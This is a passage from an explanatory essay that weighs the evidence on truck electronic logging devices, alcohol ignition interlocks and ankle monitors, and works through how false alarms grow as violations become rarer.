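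Unsafe driving here includes speeding, following too closely and frequent lane changes. In the published study, unsafe driving at one-truck firms rose 26 per cent relative to the large carriers, which is smaller than the raw figure but still large. The study concludes more cautiously that the small carriers' crashes did not fall relative to those of the large carriers and may have risen.

They explain the pattern with *offence displacement*, the idea from criminology that when the authorities watch one kind of offence more closely, people may commit more of another. Truckers paid by the mile have a motive to speed because they earn nothing when they aren't driving. Suppose a driver has to cover 660 miles. At an average of 55 mph the trip takes 12 hours, one more than the law allows. With a paper log he could drive for 12 hours and write down 11. With an ELD he can stop after 605 miles, or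 average 60 mph and finish in 11 hours. If he earns 60 cents a mile, stopping costs him $33 that day and perhaps the next load. Driving faster costs him nothing unless the police stop him, and the law does not require the log to record his speed. At 60 mph his truck carries 19 per cent more kinetic energy than at 55.

Delays increase the pressure because the 14-hour window opens when the driver comes on duty and keeps running while he waits. If loading, fuelling and checks take five hours, he has nine left, and 660 miles would require an average of more than 73 mph. In Cannon's *Survey*, Mike Riegel of the technology firm Blue Ink Tech explains that before the mandate, drivers typically edited long waits out of their paper logs so that they still had 11 hours to drive.

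Large carriers have other ways to absorb a delay. They can leave spare trailers at a customer's site, so that a driver drops off an empty one and leaves with a full one. Some use relays, in which a fresh driver takes over the trailer when the first runs out of hours. An owner with one truck has to wait while the warehouse loads it and has nobody to take over the trailer. This may be why citations rose most among the smallest firms. "Drivers have had to try to work faster", Scott said in FreightWaves' *Research reveals mixed ELD safety effects*.

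Speeding may also be the more dangerous of the two offences. The National Academies cite a federal investigation of 967 truck crashes, published in 2006, in which analysts judged that 22.9 per cent of the trucks were travelling too fast for the conditions and 13 per cent had a tired driver. These factors did not necessarily cause the crashes, and a truck could be counted in both groups. By these figures, most truck crashes involve no tired trucker, which limits what even perfect compliance with the hours rules could achieve.

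### Carriers that chose the recorders

The strongest evidence that the devices improve safety comes from firms that installed them before they had to. *Evaluating the Potential Safety Benefits of Electronic Hours-of-Service Recorders* (2014), a study for the regulator, FMCSA, by Jeffrey Hickman and colleagues at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, compared trucks with and without recorders at 11 carriers between 2008 and 2012. The sample covered 82,943 crashes over 15.6 billion miles, and the analysis adjusted for the year, the carrier, other safety equipment on the truck and whether it worked long-haul or regional routes.

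Trucks with recorders had 11.7 per cent fewer crashes per mile than trucks without them, and 5.1 per cent fewer preventable crashes, meaning those that a professional driver could and should have avoided. Violations of the driving limits were 53 per cent lower. But the rates of recordable crashes, the serious kind that Scott and colleagues later counted, and of crashes that the researchers linked to fatigue were each just 1 per cent lower. The results later appeared in a journal as *An observational study of the safety benefits of electronic logging devices* (Hickman, Guo and colleagues, 2016), but the abstract gives only the larger reductions.

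The Virginia Tech team blamed small samples for the two missing effects. That is a good explanation for the fatigue crashes, because there were only 987 of them, the researchers often did not know how long the driver had slept, and the data fit anything from a 20 per cent fall to a 22 per cent rise. It is less convincing for the almost 9,000 recordable crashes. Their margin of error runs from an 8 per cent fall to a 6 per cent rise, which excludes a fall as large as the one in total crashes.

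Total crashes were 11.7 per cent lower for trucks with recorders, but preventable crashes were only 5.1 per cent lower, so the crashes that drivers could not have prevented must have differed most. This is also odd, because a device that works by keeping drivers rested should mainly reduce preventable crashes. Two carriers listed no preventable crashes, probably because they did not classify them, so the comparison is rough. But it suggests that the trucks with recorders differed in other ways, such as where they drove.

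Carriers that choose to buy a device are likely to differ from carriers that have to, a problem called *self-selection*. A firm that buys recorders voluntarily probably already wants its drivers to obey the limits, employs someone to read the data, and can reschedule a load when a driver runs out of hours. One carrier in the study fitted recorders only to the trucks of new drivers, and the researchers excluded it because new drivers crash more. Another cut its total crash rate by 45 per cent after installing recorders, but it had started using statistical models to predict crashes at around the same time, and the researchers warned that the recorders might not be the cause. More than half of the crashes in trucks with recorders came from a single large carrier.

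The two studies therefore do not contradict each other. Hickman and colleagues studied mostly large firms that had decided to manage their drivers' hours, while Scott and colleagues studied how a law affected small firms that had resisted it. The Virginia Tech result is a poor guide to the effects of requiring the device for everyone. Hickman and colleagues acknowledged that their sample leaned towards large carriers and might not represent the whole industry.

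### Objections and later evidence

Freight demand boomed in 2018, and more freight means more trucks and more crashes. Scott and colleagues' result held after they adjusted for this with a national index of freight shipments and with registration records, which show new carriers entering the market. But neither measure shows how many miles the small carriers drove. The boom may also have changed how they drove. The National Academies cite earlier work by Scott and a co-author showing that owner-operators were especially likely to break the hours rules when prices for one-off loads were high. High prices could also tempt them to speed. Large carriers depend less on one-off loads, so small and large carriers might have diverged in 2018 even without the mandate. This is the study's most serious weakness, and it leaves open how much of the rise in speeding and crashes the logs caused.

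According to CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate*, Steve Bryan, who ran the data firm Vigillo, objected that speeding violations had fallen sharply, but he did not dispute the finding on crashes. He compared the eight months before strict enforcement with the eight months after. He credited systems that show managers how fast each truck is going, which firms often buy along with the logs. His figures cover the whole industry, so improvement at large fleets could hide a rise among one-truck firms. His "before" period also includes more than three months in which the mandate already applied.

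According to Heavy Duty Trucking, other critics argued that fatigue-related crashes would be a better test than all crashes. That measure would show whether the logs reduce fatigue, but not whether they make the roads safer, because a rested driver who speeds can still kill someone.

The study also covered only five months of strict enforcement, and drivers and shippers may have adapted since. In the University of Arkansas' *Trucking Accidents Up After Electronic Logging Device Mandate, Study Finds*, Balthrop said only that the mandate "did not immediately achieve its goal".

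Later evidence has confirmed that compliance improved but has not settled whether safety did. The share of inspections with an hours violation fell from 1.17 per cent before the mandate to 0.77 per cent between December 2018 and December 2021, according to official figures in the National Academies' review. According to Land Line's 2023 article, FMCSA told Congress that it could not isolate the effect on safety because the pandemic, new hours rules in September 2020 and a new drug-testing database had all intervened. There were 4,587 fatal crashes involving large trucks or buses in 2017 and 4,588 in 2020. The National Academies said in 2024 that the rise in speeding called the net safety benefit into question.

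Even if the regulator's forecast was right, the benefit would have been too small to see in national crash totals. The regulator forecast 1,844 fewer crashes a year, or about 35 a week. According to Land Line, Scott and colleagues' study counted 1,717 truck crashes a week before the mandate, 1,912 under light enforcement, which was mostly in winter, and 1,703 under strict enforcement. A fall of 35 would be about 2 per cent, far smaller than the swing between those periods. The forecast of 26 lives saved is an even smaller share of the 4,761 people who died in truck crashes in 2017. Comparisons between groups of carriers are more informative, and the best of them found no fall in crashes among the firms whose compliance improved most.

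The OOIDA Foundation welcomed that finding, since it had long argued that "compliance does not equal safety". But Land Line's *ELD mandate hasn't reduced crashes, study reveals* reports the foundation's concern that safety advocates would cite the rise in speeding as a reason to require speed limiters in trucks. Such a law would respond to the shift from hours violations to speeding by controlling speed as well.

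### What the logs changed in drivers' work

Karen Levy, who teaches information science at Cornell University, spent several years interviewing truckers and observing how the industry used the devices. Her book *Data Driven* (2022) opens with a story from a trucking magazine. As Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, retells it, giant machines come from a distant world to save humanity, but they cannot move because they have worked too long and must rest.

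Drivers had more practical complaints. Under the rules in force when the mandate began, a two-hour nap did not stop the 14-hour clock. A tired driver who pulled over lost two hours of earning time, and he could no longer hide the nap by rewriting his log. So the log could penalise drivers for the rest that the hours rules were meant to encourage. The 2020 changes made it easier to pause the clock with a longer break. Drivers whose hours are running out also have to find a legal place to park a truck, and most parts of the country have too few spaces.

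The logs also gave employers a way to check a driver's account of her hours. Before, a dispatcher had to take her word for how long she had been at the wheel. An ELD gives the dispatcher a record to compare with her account, even though she is the one who can feel how tired she is and see the ice on the road. In Truckers News' *New book considers the impact of electronic logging devices on drivers*, Levy says drivers took the devices to mean "We don't trust you to tell the truth."

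Electronic truck logs come bundled with functions beyond recording hours, and carriers that had to buy the devices could start using those functions. In the LPE Project's *Labor Under Many Eyes*, Levy compares the mandate with a law requiring everyone to carry a phone. Hardly anyone sells a phone that only makes calls, so people would also end up carrying a camera and a location tracker. She calls the mandate "the backbone for corporate surveillance".

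Many of the drivers Levy met thought the industry's real problems were low pay and unpaid waiting. In 2015 the Obama administration proposed that carriers pay drivers for time on duty when they were not driving, which would have given drivers less reason to hide those hours or speed to make up for them. Congress did not enact the proposal. The evidence that better pay improves safety has the same weakness as the evidence from voluntary recorders. In the 1990s the carrier J.B. Hunt raised its drivers' pay by an average of 39 per cent, and its crash rate then fell by about half. But it had also begun to recruit more experienced drivers, who crash less whatever they are paid.

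## Blocking the act: ignition interlocks

An ignition interlock keeps a driver who has been drinking from starting the car. An electronic log only records the extra driving when a truck driver exceeds her allowed hours, so the law depends on her fear that an inspector will read the record.

*Prevention* makes a forbidden act impossible, or at least harder, when someone attempts it. *Recording* leaves the act possible and keeps evidence of it. *Deterrence* leads a person to decide against the act because she expects a penalty. Recording works mostly through deterrence, so it has little effect on people who don't expect to get caught or who have drunk too much to think about it. An interlock both prevents and records, and a law requiring it may also deter drivers who have no conviction. Much of the disagreement over how well interlocks work comes from studies that measure these effects together.

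### How the device works

Engineers first tried to detect impairment directly. *Effectiveness of Ignition Interlocks for Preventing Alcohol-Impaired Driving and Alcohol-Related Crashes* (Elder, Voas and colleagues, 2011) describes a prototype called the Quick Key, which tested the driver's reaction time. People's reactions vary so much that the device rejected many sober drivers, and later designs measured alcohol in the breath instead.

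The driver blows into a handset, and the breath passes over a *fuel cell*, a small sensor with a platinum surface. The platinum makes any alcohol in the breath oxidise, which generates an electric current (LY Lawyers, 2015). The device converts the current into an alcohol reading and compares it with a preset limit. Some US states allow up to 0.04 grams per decilitre instead of the usual 0.02, while New South Wales requires zero.

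The interlock retests the driver every 20 to 30 minutes on the road, according to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates crime-prevention programmes. Without these retests, a sober friend could start the car for a drunk driver, or a driver could start drinking after setting off.

Every 30 to 60 days a technician inspects the device for tampering. According to Responsibility.org's *Ignition Interlock Devices for all DUI Offenders* (2025), the service centre also *calibrates* it, correcting its readings against a known standard, and downloads the log for the monitoring agency, which can usually penalise violations. So the interlock blocks a start immediately, but the authorities may learn of the attempt only weeks later.

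### Reoffending with the device and after it

Most interlock studies count *reoffending*, usually a new arrest for drunk driving. Cochrane's *Alcohol ignition interlocks may stop repeat drink driving offences* summarises a 2004 review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses health research. The review found ten non-randomised controlled trials and only one randomised trial, which studied Maryland drivers with several alcohol offences. In that trial, drivers assigned to the interlock programme reoffended 64 per cent less often than the others during the programme, with a margin of error from 37 to 79 per cent.

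Elder and colleagues report that only 64 per cent of the eligible drivers in that programme had the device fitted. If the interlock had stopped every user from reoffending and had no effect on the other drivers, reoffending would have fallen by exactly 64 per cent. An interlock is unlikely to be that effective, so some of the drivers without one probably also drove less, or drank less before driving.

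The other trials mostly found effects in the same direction, but their quality was low. Drivers who accept an interlock in place of a licence ban may be more willing than others to stay sober. Elder and colleagues added four newer studies to the Cochrane set and again found large falls in re-arrests. The median fall was 67 per cent, according to an earlier Responsibility.org summary, *Interlock Devices for All DUI Offenders* (2018).

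Neither review found a lasting benefit, as re-arrest rates returned to about the level of the comparison groups after the device came off. Elder and colleagues regard the interlock as a temporary form of incapacitation. It keeps a heavy drinker from driving drunk for six months or a year but does not address the drinking itself.

Some later evidence is more favourable. Responsibility.org's 2018 summary cites a study of first offenders in New Mexico's programme, whose reoffending was 61 per cent lower while they had the device and 39 per cent lower afterwards. But the gap that remained may reflect the kind of people who joined the programme. *The effectiveness of alcohol interlocks in reducing repeat drink driving* (Rahman, 2022) drew on 98,501 proven drink-driving cases in New South Wales, Australia, and found a significant reduction in reoffending while the interlock was active and a modest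 one after removal.

Transport for NSW, the state's transport agency, reports an 86 per cent reduction during the interlock period among first offenders just above 0.15, the level at which the programme began to apply to them. It compared them with similar offenders who did not qualify. This is a better comparison than most, because people close to a legal threshold usually differ little apart from the penalty they face. But it covers only those who took part, and offenders in New South Wales can choose a five-year ban instead.

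Washington state lengthens the interlock's effect by making its removal conditional. Since 2011, a driver there has had to complete the last four months of the interlock period without a violation before regaining full driving rights. According to MADD, 21 states do not require every offender to prove compliance before getting a regular licence back.

### Offenders who never install one

Many offenders in Washington avoided the device even after the state extended its requirement to all first offenders in 2004. Automotive Fleet, a trade magazine, reported that among people convicted of a simple drunk-driving offence, the share who installed an interlock rose from under 5 per cent to about a third. The group's two-year reoffending rate was 9.3 per cent in the second quarter of 2006, compared with the 10.6 per cent researchers would have expected without the change.

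The state then tightened the law several times. IIHS's *State laws mandating interlocks for all DUI offenders save lives* (2018) reports that among first offenders arrested in the last quarter of 2012, installation had reached 38 per cent and reoffending was 5.6 per cent, against an expected 7.7 per cent. It estimates that reoffending would have fallen to 2 per cent if everyone had installed an interlock.

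That estimate looks optimistic. If a fall of 2.1 points came from the 38 per cent of offenders who had the device, fitting it to all offenders would produce a fall of about 5.5 points, to roughly 2 per cent. This assumes that the whole improvement came from people who had the device and that those who avoided it would have responded equally well, though they may be the drivers most determined to keep drinking and driving.

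Many offenders avoided the requirement through a plea bargain. As the law grew stricter, more first offenders had their charge reduced to negligent or reckless driving, which did not require an interlock. Excluding those cases, the installation rate was 54 per cent. Other offenders gave up driving or drove without a licence. There may be many of the latter, since more than half of drivers with a suspended licence keep driving, according to CrimeSolutions.

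Cost matters too. The Spokesman-Review, a Washington newspaper, reported that compliance in the state rises with income and that an interlock costs about $2,700 a year there, well above the usual national estimates. Brandon Villanti, who manages the State Patrol's interlock programme, said Washington was among the leading states on compliance but that it was "still not great".

An offender who installs the device can still drive another car, because the interlock monitors only the vehicle it is wired to. The log gives some indirect evidence, since a car that covers almost no miles in two months has probably been parked. But it does not show whether the offender took the bus or borrowed a car. Truck logs have the same gap because they do not record the driving a trucker does in his own car, as in the New Jersey crash.

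### Do interlock laws reduce deaths?

A single state's death count is a poor guide to the effect of an interlock law. Oregon recorded 137 drunk-driving deaths in 2008, the year of its all-offender law, 70 in 2010 and 154 in 2015, according to KFF Health News' *No-Go On Drunken Driving*. Researchers therefore compare many states over many years, and the main studies have produced quite different estimates.

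| | Kaufman and Wiebe | McGinty and colleagues | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 1999–2013 | 1982–2013 | 2001–2019 |
| What they counted | Deaths in crashes where a driver had any alcohol, per 100,000 people | Fatal crashes with a driver above 0.08, per licensed driver | Drivers at 0.08 or above in fatal crashes |
| What they compared it with | States without an all-offender law | Rates before and after each type of law | States and periods with no requirement |
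| Difference under all-offender laws | 15% lower | 7% lower | 26% lower |

Elinore Kaufman and Douglas Wiebe (2016) compared 18 states that had adopted all-offender laws by 2013 with 32 that had not, in a difference-in-differences analysis. The adjusted death rate was 4.7 per 100,000 people a year with such a law and 5.5 without. The difference of 0.8 is uncertain, with a margin of error from 0.1 to 1.5, according to the review *Motor Vehicle Safety*. *Impact of State Ignition Interlock Laws on Alcohol-Involved Crash Deaths*, a conference version of the study, reports that the effect became visible only three years after a law began. A delay is plausible because courts apply a new law only to new cases, so the number of cars with the device grows slowly.

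Lincoln Daily News' *Ignition lock laws cut alcohol-related crash deaths* reports that deaths in crashes without alcohol did not differ between the two groups of states. That supports the finding, since a general improvement in road safety would have reduced those deaths too. The alcohol data are weaker because many drivers in fatal crashes have no test result. CrimeSolutions reports that a check on ten states with results for at least half of drivers found no statistically significant difference between alcohol-involved and other crashes, though ten states may be too few to show one.

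*Ignition Interlock Laws* (McGinty, Tung and colleagues, 2017) used monthly data from all 50 states and found that laws requiring interlocks for all drink-driving offenders reduced fatal crashes involving drivers over the legal alcohol limit by 7 per cent, or about 1,250 crashes in total. Laws covering only high-risk offenders seemed to help only after two years, if at all. The study adjusted for other road-safety laws (Medical Xpress, *Ignition interlock laws reduce alcohol-involved fatal crashes*, 2017).

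Almost every state has some interlock law, so few states can serve as a comparison group. In the study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh and colleagues instead used drivers in fatal crashes that involved nobody impaired, in the same state and quarter. Traffic, safer cars and speed limits affect those crashes too, but interlocks should have little effect on them. Laws covering only repeat offenders were associated with 9 per cent fewer impaired drivers in fatal crashes, laws that also covered offenders with very high alcohol levels with 20 per cent fewer, and laws covering all offenders with 26 per cent fewer.

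The estimates differ partly because they use different baselines. The 26 per cent reduction is relative to having no interlock requirement, and by 2019 only six states had none. A state that already covers repeat and high-alcohol offenders would gain much less by extending the requirement to all offenders. The same study's figures imply that for every 100 impaired drivers under no law, there would be 80 under the partial law and 74 under the full one, so the extension would reduce the number by about 7.5 per cent. Many of Kaufman and Wiebe's 32 comparison states had partial laws, which would also make their estimate smaller.

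The estimates also depend on the statistical models. McGinty and colleagues adjusted for the national rate of drunk-driving crashes. Teoh and colleagues object that successful interlock laws would lower that rate, so adjusting for it would hide some of their effect. But Teoh and colleagues did not adjust for other drunk-driving laws, so their estimate may include the effects of anything else a state did at the same time. IIHS first published that estimate as 16 per cent and raised it to 26 after peer review and adding more years of data. In the raw 2019 counts, all-offender states had 32 impaired drivers for every 100 drivers in unimpaired fatal crashes, compared with 29 in states with no requirement, so the benefit appears only after the model adjusts for differences between states.

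A rough calculation suggests that blocking alone cannot produce a 26 per cent reduction. Elder and colleagues put the share of fatally injured drinking drivers with an earlier drunk-driving offence at 35 to 40 per cent. If all of them had a permanent interlock that cut their drunk driving by 64 per cent, deaths among drinking drivers would fall by 22 to 26 per cent. In practice, an interlock order often lasts about six months and many offenders never comply, so the reduction would be smaller.

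Either the laws also deter people with no conviction, or the estimate is too high. Teoh and colleagues cite some evidence of deterrence. A study of Nova Scotia's programme found fewer alcohol-related charges and crashes among drivers in general, not only participants, and single-vehicle night-time crashes, which often involve drink, fell 8 per cent after Washington extended its law to first offenders. Still, McGinty and colleagues' 7 per cent fits the number of devices on the road much better.

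### Blowing while driving

None of these studies could detect a crash caused by a retest. The driver has several minutes to pull over, but nothing forces her to. If she keeps driving at 60 mph and takes five seconds to reach for the handset and blow, the car travels 440 feet while her attention is divided. If she is sober and crashes, the crash is recorded as one without alcohol. The main counts in Kaufman and Wiebe and in McGinty and colleagues would leave it out. Teoh and colleagues' method would put it in the comparison group, which would make interlock laws look slightly better.

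Kaufman and Wiebe's finding that other deaths did not differ between states makes a large effect unlikely. But drivers with interlocks are such a small share of all drivers that a few dozen extra deaths would not show up. A legislature could reduce the risk by requiring fewer retests or giving drivers more time to stop, but either change would make it easier for a drunk driver to use a sober friend's breath.

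### 5.7 million blocked starts

In June 2026 MADD reported, using data from the main suppliers, that interlocks had stopped 5,695,274 attempts to drive at 0.08 or above between December 2006 and the end of 2025. Its press release, *In-Car Breathalyzers Prevented 5.7 Million Drunk Driving Attempts Since 2006* (2026), calls each blocked start "a drunk driving crash that may never happen".

Most drunk trips end without a crash, so a blocked start usually prevents a dangerous drive rather than a collision. Some blocked starts don't prevent even that, because the driver may take another car, or may have blown only to find out whether she was over the limit, knowing the device would stop her if she was. MADD also counts attempts rather than people, so someone who tries several times in one morning may be counted several times.

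The number of blocked starts also depends heavily on how many devices are in use. Texas, Wisconsin and California have the highest totals, and MADD gives all three an F for their interlock laws. The national count of blocked starts fell from 404,930 in 2023 to 336,883 in 2025, which could mean that offenders were drinking less before driving or that fewer of them had the device.

MADD counted 2.3 million blocked starts from 2006 to 2016, and McGinty and colleagues estimated that 1,250 fatal crashes were prevented. If blocked starts had prevented all of those crashes, that would be about one fatal crash prevented for every 1,800 blocked starts. This ratio is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the two figures cover different periods and states, and it leaves out injuries. The benefit is real, but far smaller than a total in the millions suggests.

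### Breath alcohol and hours at the wheel

Breath alcohol is a proxy, as driving time is, but a much better one. *CDC Grand Rounds*, a publication of the US public health agency, explains that alcohol in the blood directly affects driving and that more of it does more harm. The link between hours at the wheel and crashes is looser because it depends on how tired the driver is. The Quick Key shows that a useful proxy must not only be close to the harm but also reliably separate dangerous cases from safe ones. Slow reactions are closer to a crash than alcohol is, but the device could not tell a drunk driver from a slow one.

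That probably explains part of the interlock's better safety record, though the two devices improved compliance by similar amounts. Reoffending fell by 64 per cent in the Maryland trial, and the share of truck inspections with an hours violation fell by 58 per cent under strict enforcement. The main difference was in crashes. Studies of interlock laws found fewer deaths, while small trucking firms obeyed the hours limits better but had no fewer crashes.

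A trucker who loses an hour of driving can make up the time by speeding, but a drinker whose car won't start gains nothing by driving faster later. Interlocks also go to an unusually dangerous group. Convicted drunk drivers are 4.1 times as likely as the average licensed driver to be in a fatal crash while intoxicated, according to Elder and colleagues. The truck mandate, by contrast, covers millions of drivers, most of them not tired at any given moment.

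Nobody has tested how much of the difference comes from the proxy and how much from blocking. But a truck log that cut the engine after 11 hours would still measure hours rather than fatigue. It would strand rested drivers at the roadside, and it would have let the New Jersey driver start his shift.

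## False alarms when violations are rare: ankle monitors and impairment sensors

An ignition interlock in every new car, instead of only in offenders' cars, would mostly test people who had drunk nothing. Every monitor makes mistakes, and the rarer violations are among the people it checks, the larger its share of false alerts. Ankle monitors have had this problem for years. It is also a main reason US regulators have not carried out a 2021 law that requires impairment sensors in all new cars.

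### The share of alerts that are true

How far an authority can trust an alert depends on three quantities. *Sensitivity* is the share of real violations that set off an alert. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of cases without a violation that set one off anyway. The *base rate* is the share of all cases in which a violation is really taking place. With sensitivity *s*, false-alarm rate *f* and base rate *b*:

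share of alerts that are true = (*s* × *b*) / (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

The top of the fraction gives the true alerts, and the bottom gives all alerts, true and false.

Suppose a device checks 100,000 cases, and one in 1,000 involves a violation. Its sensitivity is 99 per cent and its false-alarm rate is 0.1 per cent. It catches 99 of the 100 violations, and it also flags about 100 of the 99,900 innocent cases. About half of its alerts are therefore false, although it judged 99.9 per cent of all cases correctly. The same device does much better or worse with a different base rate:

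| Base rate | True alerts per 100,000 cases | False alerts per 100,000 cases | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9,900 | 90 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 990 | 99 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 100 | 9% |

Greater sensitivity would hardly help. Even if the device caught all 100 violations in the first example, half of its alerts would still be false, because false alarms come from the innocent cases. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01 per cent would make about 91 per cent of alerts true.

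People often use "false-alarm rate" to mean the share of alerts that are false, which is a different number. In the example, the false-alarm rate is 0.1 per cent, but 50 per cent of alerts are false. The best-known figure on ankle monitors is that 80 per cent of alerts in Chicago were false, which does not mean that the monitors were wrong 80 per cent of the time.

### What sets off an ankle monitor

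The older kind of ankle monitor sends a radio signal to a base station in the wearer's home, so the supervising authority can tell whether she is within range. If she leaves during her curfew, the authority knows that she has gone but not where.

A satellite monitor calculates its position from satellite signals and reports it over the mobile phone network, so it needs both links to work properly. The Massachusetts Probation Service's devices normally upload their minute-by-minute positions once an hour but send alerts immediately, according to its brief for the case in which the state's highest court ended automatic monitoring of sex offenders (Massachusetts Probation Service, 2019).

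The most common problem is a lost signal. Walls and roofs block satellite signals, and people spend most of the day indoors. The Massachusetts devices send one alert if they lose the satellite signal for five minutes and then keep moving, and another if they cannot reach the phone network for 90 minutes after a missed upload. In 2011 California officials tested the devices that tracked nearly half of the state's monitored sex offenders and found no signal 55 per cent of the time. The manufacturer blamed buildings, cars and trees, according to the Los Angeles Times' *GPS monitoring alerts overwhelm probation officers* (2014).

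A monitor can also report the wrong place, an error called *drift*. It calculates its distance from each satellite from the time the signal takes to arrive. A signal that bounces off a building takes longer, so the calculated position shifts. The Massachusetts agency cites an industry standard under which 90 per cent of recorded positions are accurate to within 30 feet. At one position a minute, that would allow 48 positions during eight hours of sleep to be more than 30 feet off, which is far enough to place a sleeping person in the street. Errors tend to come in clusters, so some nights would have none and others many more than 48.

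A case worker gives an example in the *Electronic Monitoring Review* (2022), which a consulting firm and the court-reform group Chicago Appleseed wrote for Cook County, Illinois. The sheriff's office accused a client of leaving home, and its map appeared to show him sprinting around the neighbourhood and down its alleys. He insisted that he had not gone out, and the office later withdrew the accusation without explanation. One remedy is a *beacon*, a small base station in the home. When the wearer is within 50 to 100 feet of it, the monitor switches off satellite tracking and relies on radio.

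Batteries cause many alerts because the wearer has to charge the device on her leg for two hours or more every day. The Massachusetts agency advises against charging overnight because the magnetic charger comes loose when the wearer turns over. The strap contains an optical fibre that carries light in a loop, and anything that interrupts the light sets off an alert. An officer has to see the strap to know whether the wearer cut it or it failed.

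Some alerts result from where forbidden zones are drawn. Los Angeles County had marked out more than 4,800 schools, parks and other forbidden places, about one per square mile. A union official told the Los Angeles Times that a single trip on the city's Red Line train would set off ten alerts as it passed schools. In Massachusetts, some people repeatedly set off alerts because their drive to a new job crossed a forbidden zone. An officer could fix that by asking the court to redraw the zone.

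Strictly speaking, not all of these alerts are false alarms. A wearer whose battery is flat has broken the condition to keep the monitor charged, even if he is asleep at home. A missed curfew is a violation even when the cause is a traffic jam. The share of false alerts therefore depends on whether an analyst counts every broken rule as a true alert or only the conduct the court was worried about.

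### Alert counts in Chicago, Los Angeles and Massachusetts

The Chicago figure comes from Radical Innovation for Social Change, a University of Chicago research lab that supplied the sheriff's office with software and analysis. On 21 January 2021 its researchers told the sheriff's staff that 80 per cent of alerts from the satellite devices were false, and that 15 per cent of wearers set off a false alert each day. A nonprofit, Transparency Chicago, obtained the researchers' slides through a public-records request. In *False Alarms*, a 2022 article for two Chicago news outlets, Chapman and Frazier give the figure as more than 80 per cent and report the researchers' warning that false alerts could distract staff from serious ones. Neither account explains how the researchers decided that an alert was false.

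Other Cook County data also show many false alarms, but a lower share. The county's reviewers obtained a record of all alerts in the call centre's system from April 2020 to April 2021. There were more than 167,000, about 460 a day, and the sheriff's staff had closed only 11 per cent of them. Of the alerts they closed, 52.8 per cent were false alarms or equipment faults. The call centre probably dismissed many obvious errors before they reached the sheriff, which would explain the lower share. The two sources may also have counted different things. If 15 per cent of some 3,600 wearers had a false alert each day, there would be 540 false alerts a day, more than the call centre's average for all alerts.

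The reviewers found that 88 per cent of wearers never went missing without a satisfactory explanation. If each of the others went missing once during an average stay of 129 days, there was about one disappearance per 1,000 days of wear, the same base rate as in the worked example. But the false-alarm rate was about 15 per cent a day, compared with 0.1 per cent in the example. At those rates, fewer than one alert in 100 would point to a real disappearance. Most of the 20 per cent of alerts that the researchers counted as true must then have been for lesser breaches, such as a few minutes outside.

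In Los Angeles the main problem was the number of alerts. Until November 2013 the probation department sent every alert to every officer who supervised anyone with a satellite monitor, and some officers received more than 1,000 in a day. After the department stopped this, the system still produced more than 20,000 messages a month. That is about 670 a day, and some were true, so the total doesn't support the "thousands of false alerts each day" reported in Prison Legal News' *GPS Monitoring System in Los Angeles Plagued by False Alerts, Ignored Alarms*. In one overnight shift, 65 offenders set off 135 alerts, and no officer responded to any of them.

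Massachusetts runs its own monitoring centre and has published more about what happens to each alert. In 2018 the centre handled about 1,700 alerts a day from satellite monitors and home alcohol testers combined. By 2020 it handled about 1,300 a day, and about 4,100 people wore satellite monitors, according to GBH News, a Boston public broadcaster. That is roughly one alert per wearer every three days. The head of the programme said the most common alert was for lost satellite contact. GBH News describes a terminally ill 75-year-old man who had to leave a second-hand shop in his wheelchair to find a signal in the car park.

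Only about 1 per cent of the alerts led to an arrest warrant. A defence lawyer cited this as evidence of faulty equipment, but the probation service replied that it showed successful monitoring. Its staff call the wearer, check the explanation against the location data and usually resolve the alert. If traffic makes someone late for curfew, for instance, they may allow more time and track her journey home. The reply is partly reasonable, because an alert that ends without a warrant can still be true, but the warrants do not show how many alerts were true. Of the warrants issued over satellite monitors in the first seven months of 2018, 42.5 per cent were for failing to charge the device, the most common reason.

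### Missed alarms and the makers' reply

False alarms also make real ones easier to miss. In upstate New York, federal probation officers received so many that they chose to ignore tampering alerts that cleared within five minutes. In 2013 a man facing child pornography charges broke his strap, taped it together and left the working device at home. He then raped a ten-year-old girl and killed her mother. A federal judge's report found that officers in 12 of the 94 federal court districts routinely ignored short alerts, and court officials ordered them to stop.

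The five-minute rule ignored brief alerts to lower the false-alarm rate, because a loose strap or a blocked signal often corrects itself. But it also lowered sensitivity, because a person could cut a strap and repair it within five minutes. Responding to every alert restores the sensitivity only if officers have time to do it. In Los Angeles, a 2013 audit found more than a dozen cases in which officers had not noticed that a device was dead, and one offender went untracked for 45 days.

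Manufacturers reply that officials expect too much. The Associated Press' *Some ankle bracelet alarms go unchecked* (2013) reports that manufacturers never meant the devices to be foolproof. They deliberately make most straps easy to cut, partly because a strap could get in the way of medical equipment. Steve Logan, who ran the company that monitored California's sex offenders, called the monitor a tool and "not a silver bullet". According to The Durango Herald, a spokesman for BI, a Colorado company that made about half of the bracelets in use in the US, recalled that officers had at first expected the technology to free them to play golf, when in fact somebody had to go through large amounts of data.

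After a county audit found one device in four faulty, Los Angeles County's supplier, Sentinel, similarly blamed most of the problems on untrained officers and on wearers who did not follow instructions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *GPS monitoring*. But a Sentinel executive also wrote, in a plan sent to the county, that the frequency of alerts was overwhelming officers. The makers are right that many alerts come from flat batteries and badly drawn zones, which better training and smaller caseloads could reduce, but training cannot stop wearers from losing the GPS signal indoors.

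More recent figures from Chicago show how much the count of violations depends on the threshold officials set. The county court, which took over new cases from the sheriff in April 2025, counted an absence as a major violation only after 48 hours until 28 January 2026, when it cut the threshold to three hours. The Circuit Court of Cook County (2026) reported in May that recorded absences had risen but alarms had not, and attributed the rise to better detection rather than more violations. That is plausible, because the devices were already sending alarms for the shorter absences. But the court's count also includes wearers whose device has lost power or its connection, and some of them may be at home. The court's announcement gives no estimate of how many alerts are false.

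The court also faces pressure to be stricter. In October 2026 the county's chief prosecutor, Eileen Burke, said the killing of a cleaner at a train station showed that the monitoring system was broken, according to CBS News' *Cook County State's Attorney Eileen Burke says murder of CTA janitor proof*. Officials get blamed publicly much more often for a missed alarm than for a false one, so they have a reason to accept many false alerts to avoid one miss.

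### Reoffending under monitoring

False alarms are easier to justify if monitoring reduces crime, and whether it does depends on what it replaces. The best comparisons of monitoring with prison come from courts that assign cases to judges more or less at random, where some judges order monitors much more readily than others. The groups of people who come before different judges should be alike, so a later difference in their offending probably comes from the sentence.

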